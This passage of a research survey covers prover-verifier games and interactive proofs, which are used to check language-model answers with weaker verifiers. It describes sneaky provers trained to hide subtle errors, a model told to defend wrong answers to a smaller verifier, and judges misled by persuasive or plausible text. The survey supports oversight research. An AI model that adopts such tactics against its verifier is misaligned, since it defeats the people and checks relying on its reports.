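The mathematical guarantee concerns the evidence that Merlin selects. Its precision is the chance that another input containing the same evidence has the same right answer. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Arthur fails with Merlin's evidence, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur. If the two classes are equally common, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the average precision is at least

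$$1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1 - \epsilon_c + (\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}$$

Deiseroth and colleagues treat the right answer as one class and everything else as the other, and set both $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ to 1. If both error rates are 10%, the precision is then at least 80%. By the entropy formula given earlier, the evidence carries at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the answer, out of a possible 1 bit.

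The number $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where both could use the same evidence. If Morgana succeeds only half as often, the guarantee in this example falls from 0.28 bits to 0.14. The theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes the result too optimistic, although Parcalabescu writes that it makes the result too pessimistic. A weak Morgana rarely fools Arthur, so soundness looks high, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 then overstates the guarantee. In the method's favour, Merlin and Morgana use the same search, and Parcalabescu reports that its choices closely match those of an exhaustive search.

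The other number, $\kappa$, accounts for evidence that is spread across many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with two classes of seven pictures. One class has six pictures that each show a different fruit, and one picture of six fish. The other has six pictures that each show a different one of those fish, and one picture of all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so Arthur can't infer the class from seeing one. But if Merlin sends fruit for the first class and fish for the second, Arthur goes wrong on only one picture in seven, whatever Morgana does. With $\kappa$ set to 1, the formula would give a precision of at least 71%, when the true figure is 50%. The correct value of $\kappa$ is 6. Wäldchen and colleagues say they can't yet confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset, although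 their bound held in tests on handwritten digits.

A further problem is that language models can answer from memory. Under the definition Deiseroth and colleagues use, a right answer counts as sound even when Morgana has hidden all the evidence, so a model that had memorized every answer would get perfect scores without reading the text. In Parcalabescu's article, Arthur must refuse to answer when given Morgana's version, which fixes this.

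The earlier paper's information scores also don't match its error rates. On TriviaQA, the paper reports a score of 0.55 for the Qwen model after the game and 0.17 after ordinary training. Applying its formula to the completeness and soundness values in the same table gives about 0.44 and 0.55, which reverses the order.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over a test set, so it can't certify a particular answer. It also covers only whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a perfectly sound verifier would accept a turnout figure that the newspaper had misprinted.

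## What changes when the generator may try to mislead the verifier?

Morgana, the adversary in the Merlin-Arthur protocols, can only hide parts of a real document. A generator that writes its own arguments can also invent facts, skip steps or hide a mistake in a long calculation. The scoring determines whether the generator gains anything from this.

Players in the consensus game share payoffs, so they can collude on a code unrelated to the truth, but opposed payoffs make such a code useless. Suppose the verifier scores when its verdict is right, while the generator scores whenever the verdict is "yes". Both players score from a "yes" to the claim that Obama was born in Honolulu, but only the generator scores from a "yes" to the claim that he was born in Nairobi. The generator would therefore soon attach any phrase that reliably earned a "yes" to false claims too.

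### Questions with a hidden coin

Computer scientists have studied this situation since 1985 as interactive proofs. They call the generator a prover and usually assume that it is far more capable than the verifier but can't be trusted.

Suppose two pens look identical to a colour-blind verifier, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier shows one pen in each hand, puts both hands behind their back, tosses a coin and swaps the pens if it lands heads. They show the pens again and ask, "Did I swap them?" The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering ten such questions correctly. Ten right answers therefore give the verifier strong evidence that the colours differ, even though the verifier can't see the difference.

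A procedure like this is complete if an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound if no prover can get a false one accepted. Both properties allow for a small error:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{true claim, honest prover}) \ge 1-\epsilon_c, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false claim, any prover}) \le \epsilon_s$$

With ten questions about the pens, $\epsilon_c$ is 0 and $\epsilon_s$ is 1/1,024. Completeness needs only one good prover, while soundness has to hold against every possible prover. Soundness is possible here because skill doesn't help a prover guess the hidden coin.

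*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) extends the theory to verifiers who make mistakes. If a false claim passes a correctly executed check with probability $q$, and the verifier executes the check correctly with probability $c$, then a false claim passes each round with probability at most $1-c(1-q)$. Suppose the verifier loses track of the pens in 2% of rounds. With five questions, the verifier accepts a false claim at most 3.5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. With ten, the first bound falls to 0.1%, but the second falls to 82%, because each extra question is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

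Each question also needs a good chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a prover claims that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements, but one speaker is due in two rooms at once. Ten randomly chosen checks would miss that conflict 82% of the time. Ten questions about the pens are far more effective because a false claim fails each one half the time.

### Why the verifier should commit first

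In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had neural networks learn a method of proof instead of designing one by hand. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question, and the prover sends it a single message arguing for "yes", even when the right answer is "no". The verifier's loss falls as it puts more probability on the right answer, and the prover's loss falls as the verifier puts more probability on "yes".

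The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover does, and half the right answers are "yes". The verifier can then learn what each message tends to mean. If the messages lead it to give "yes" a probability of 0.9 when that is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, the prover's average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\log 0.9 - \log 0.1) = 1.20$$

If the messages carry no information, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time, and the prover's loss is only log 2, or 0.69. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

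If both players choose their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound method is an equilibrium. There is also a useless equilibrium in which the verifier ignores every message, as in the flag game where the sender always raises red.

If the verifier commits first, it has to allow for the prover's best response. A verifier that accepts weak arguments will receive weak arguments for false claims. It does better with a rule that only true claims can satisfy, so that the prover has to send real evidence to get a "yes". Game theorists call the outcome when one player leads and the other responds a Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium is complete and sound if a suitable rule exists and the verifier commits before it sees the case. If it saw a true claim first, it could choose to always answer "yes", which would be correct for that claim but useless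 for telling later true claims from false ones.

In one experiment, the verifier had to judge the colour of the single plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. It could look at only part of the grid, so it needed the prover to point to a place. After training, the prover pointed to the plus when the right answer was "yes". Otherwise, it pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

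Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the right answer rejected none. (The results table calls these figures precision, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. The captions, which call them specificity, appear to be right.)

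### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. They wanted solutions to grade-school maths problems that were not only correct but also legible, meaning easy for someone else to check. Prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. Each round had two phases:

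1. The verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, learning to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that made it either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it scored highly.

The new solutions were then added to the verifier's training data, and both models started the next round from their original weights. An answer key determined which solutions were correct, so the prover couldn't earn the helpful reward just by being persuasive.

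OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed over training. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round of training multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. One from the third round gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. All the multiplication in the later solution is right, so a reader has to compare it with the problem to find the mistake.

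The main comparison was with a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose furthest, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Half the solutions were correct. They excluded four people whose judgements were no better than chance. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

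People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds of the game. By the end, its solutions were correct much more often than those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were as easy to judge, but no easier.

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy given up to make solutions easier to follow. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the accuracy gained by training for correctness alone. Some of this loss may have been avoidable. The comparison model could have stopped training earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to follow, though Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

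Kirchner and colleagues' evidence on deception is weaker than their abstract suggests. They report that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people. The participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. If the trend is real, the training that makes the model's honest solutions easier to check also teaches it to write errors that people miss, because the helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two prompts.

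The method worked only with verifiers of a suitable size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers with unreadable output. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

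### Solving first and explaining afterwards

A prover in this game has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) divides this work between two models. The first, a solver, is trained only for correctness and then frozen. The second, a translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that is easy to check, and is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. The game then pits this faithful translator against a sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different answer.

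The solver and translators started from Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, and the verifier started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The translator's prompt makes this easy, because it contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The ordinary game also did unusually badly here, keeping about 27% of the gain from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that another cause could be that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof.

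We still know little about how easy the translations are to check, because Kim and Lee ran no test with people. They report that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing errors, and that the faithful translator's text became shorter and better structured.

Their example shows why a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers but answers 126. A reader has to supply the missing step to tell which answer is right. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general problem that reasoning can be coherent at every point and still skip steps that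 only a strong model can fill in.

The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and a faithful translator has to present those wrong answers as clearly as the right ones. The verifier would need to reject them, but Kim and Lee don't report how often it did.

Other recent work suggests that the loss of legibility may sometimes be small. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for correctness alone also produced the least legible reasoning, but it lowered the average legibility score by only 2.1 points. Training the model with several listener models kept the score at 94.1. These scores measure how easy the reasoning is to read and follow, which is less demanding than letting a reader catch a subtle error.

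### What several rounds of questions add

In all these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier gives its verdict. That rules out the test with the pens, because the prover can only assert in a single message that the colours differ. For the test to work, the verifier has to ask something the prover couldn't predict.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) compare what idealised players could prove under different rules. With one message from the prover, the verifier can check problems in the class NP, where a short proof can confirm a "yes". With several rounds, it can check any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. With a second prover that can't communicate with the first, the verifier can check still more problems by cross-examining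 the two separately.

They also show that the guarantee for the one-message game depends on restrictions, such as a prover that always sends the same message for the same case. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be complete and sound. Their version uses worst-case instead of average performance and allows several rounds, so that equilibria again correspond to valid proofs. Finding such an equilibrium is still difficult, and their experiments don't use the more advanced training methods that the theory suggests.

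In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of about ten points each were the same apart from their labels. The verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With several rounds, verifiers learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. The one-message game brought no improvement, because the verifier cannot name a point. Two-prover versions, in which this method is harder to learn, brought no improvement either. The experiment shows that a verifier can learn to ask useful questions, but the task suits questioning unusually well, so the result does not show how often questions would help on ordinary tasks.

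In the second, more realistic experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the games with several rounds of questions improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained to work alone, more than the one-message game did.

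Part of that lead came from a weak baseline. The lone verifier had learned to reject too many programs because its training data included only the cases it had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day sometimes substituted the right verdict during training, the lone verifier's accuracy rose greatly, while the games' accuracy changed little. The same correction did reduce the share of programs that the games' verifiers misjudged in all ten attempts. These results therefore support questioning more as a way to avoid persistent mistakes than as a way to raise average accuracy.

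Current models can also question one another without special training. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a prover gives an answer and three to five supporting claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier.

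| Method | Model calls per question | Questions reported | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges from the verifier | about 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| The same, with at least one challenge required | about 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| Eight separate answers, all the same | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |

Requiring eight identical answers yields answers to more questions than the stricter version of the dialogue, and more of them are right, but it takes two more calls. The dialogue does catch some mistakes that this test misses. When all eight answers agreed but the verifier did not approve, the answer was wrong on 8 questions and right on 27. Using both tests raises accuracy to 96.3% on the 54% of questions that pass, but withholds those 27 correct answers.

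The dialogue failed when the questions were too hard for the verifier. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the verifier accepted 74% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

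### Would a new prover get through?

Soundness must hold against every possible prover, but an experiment can test only a few. A verifier that is not misled by the provers it trained with may have learned patterns specific to those provers rather than how to recognise errors.

Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against finished verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round of training, a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for their full 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute was still fooled by two of the three until four rounds later. Training had made the verifiers harder to fool, which is useful, but the experiment set the 8,000-step limit, and Kirchner and colleagues say their attacks are far from complete.

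Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran a similar test on the dialogue between Sonnet and Haiku. They gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6.1%). When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), but the difference could be due to chance.

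Haiku did worse with Sonnet's honest mistakes, accepting 7 of 47, or 14.9%. This is probably because honest mistakes occur on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak, while the deliberate ones were spread across all questions, including easy ones. The low acceptance rates for deliberate deception therefore don't show that Haiku would catch a lie on a question it finds difficult. Sonnet also wasn't trained against this verifier, unlike the provers that defeated Kirchner and colleagues' smaller verifier.

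A stronger reply to the objection is to use checks with a proven chance of exposing a false claim. For these, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove a limit on false acceptance that holds whatever the prover does, even if it adapts to every question. Their example is checking a claimed product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with a test that a wrong product fails at least half the time. With a fixed amount of human effort, five such checks let a false claim through at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for doing the whole multiplication by hand. The figures for human reliability are assumptions, and if the assumed difficulty of the multiplication is halved, doing it by hand is reliable enough too. The larger limitation is that a language model's verdict can't serve as one of these checks, because it has no proven error rate.

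Many claims about language also depend on human judgement, which no formula can check. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study claims that combine many such judgements. An efficient proof is impossible in general, because the result may depend on every one of them. It becomes possible if changing any small share of the judgements would leave the result the same. Suppose a prover reports how people would judge 1,000 reviews, and reversing any 5% of the judgements would not change the overall verdict. To support a false verdict, the prover would have to misreport more than 50 judgements, and checking 60 at random would give a better than 95% chance of catching at least one misreport.

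This condition rules out many important cases. Chen, Kalai and Xi open with the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so a single bad passage would change the verdict. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against occasional human error, but not against a prover that misreports only the judgements on the one bad passage.

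### Can persuasive writing replace proof?

A weak verifier may also reward a solution for sounding right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 language models tested as judges often gave higher scores to incorrect maths solutions when the text included persuasive language. GPT-4o was the least affected, but the scores it gave still rose by up to 4.2%. A prover rewarded for such scores during training would learn to use persuasive language.

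Kirchner and colleagues' verifier benefited from training on failed attempts to persuade it. Once a persuasive phrase had appeared in enough wrong solutions, the phrase was no longer evidence that a solution was right. This works only if helpful and sneaky solutions look alike. If all the sneaky solutions shared a distinctive style, the verifier could learn to reject that style without learning to check the mathematics.

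They tested for this by training a very small classifier to tell the two roles apart. The classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last. With a different reward, which gave no credit for persuasiveness unless the solution also fitted the prover's role, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The main method therefore seems to have removed the most obvious stylistic clues, although clues too subtle for the small classifier could have remained.

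Filtering out flattery, urgency and appeals to authority wouldn't be enough to stop a generator from misleading the verifier. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing misleading explanations for judges that read both images and text. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each one contained. Their ratings agreed closely with one another but had almost no correlation with how far the explanations misled the judges. A plain description of something that isn't in the picture can mislead a judge as well as an emotional appeal can, and the judge can catch it only by looking at the picture.
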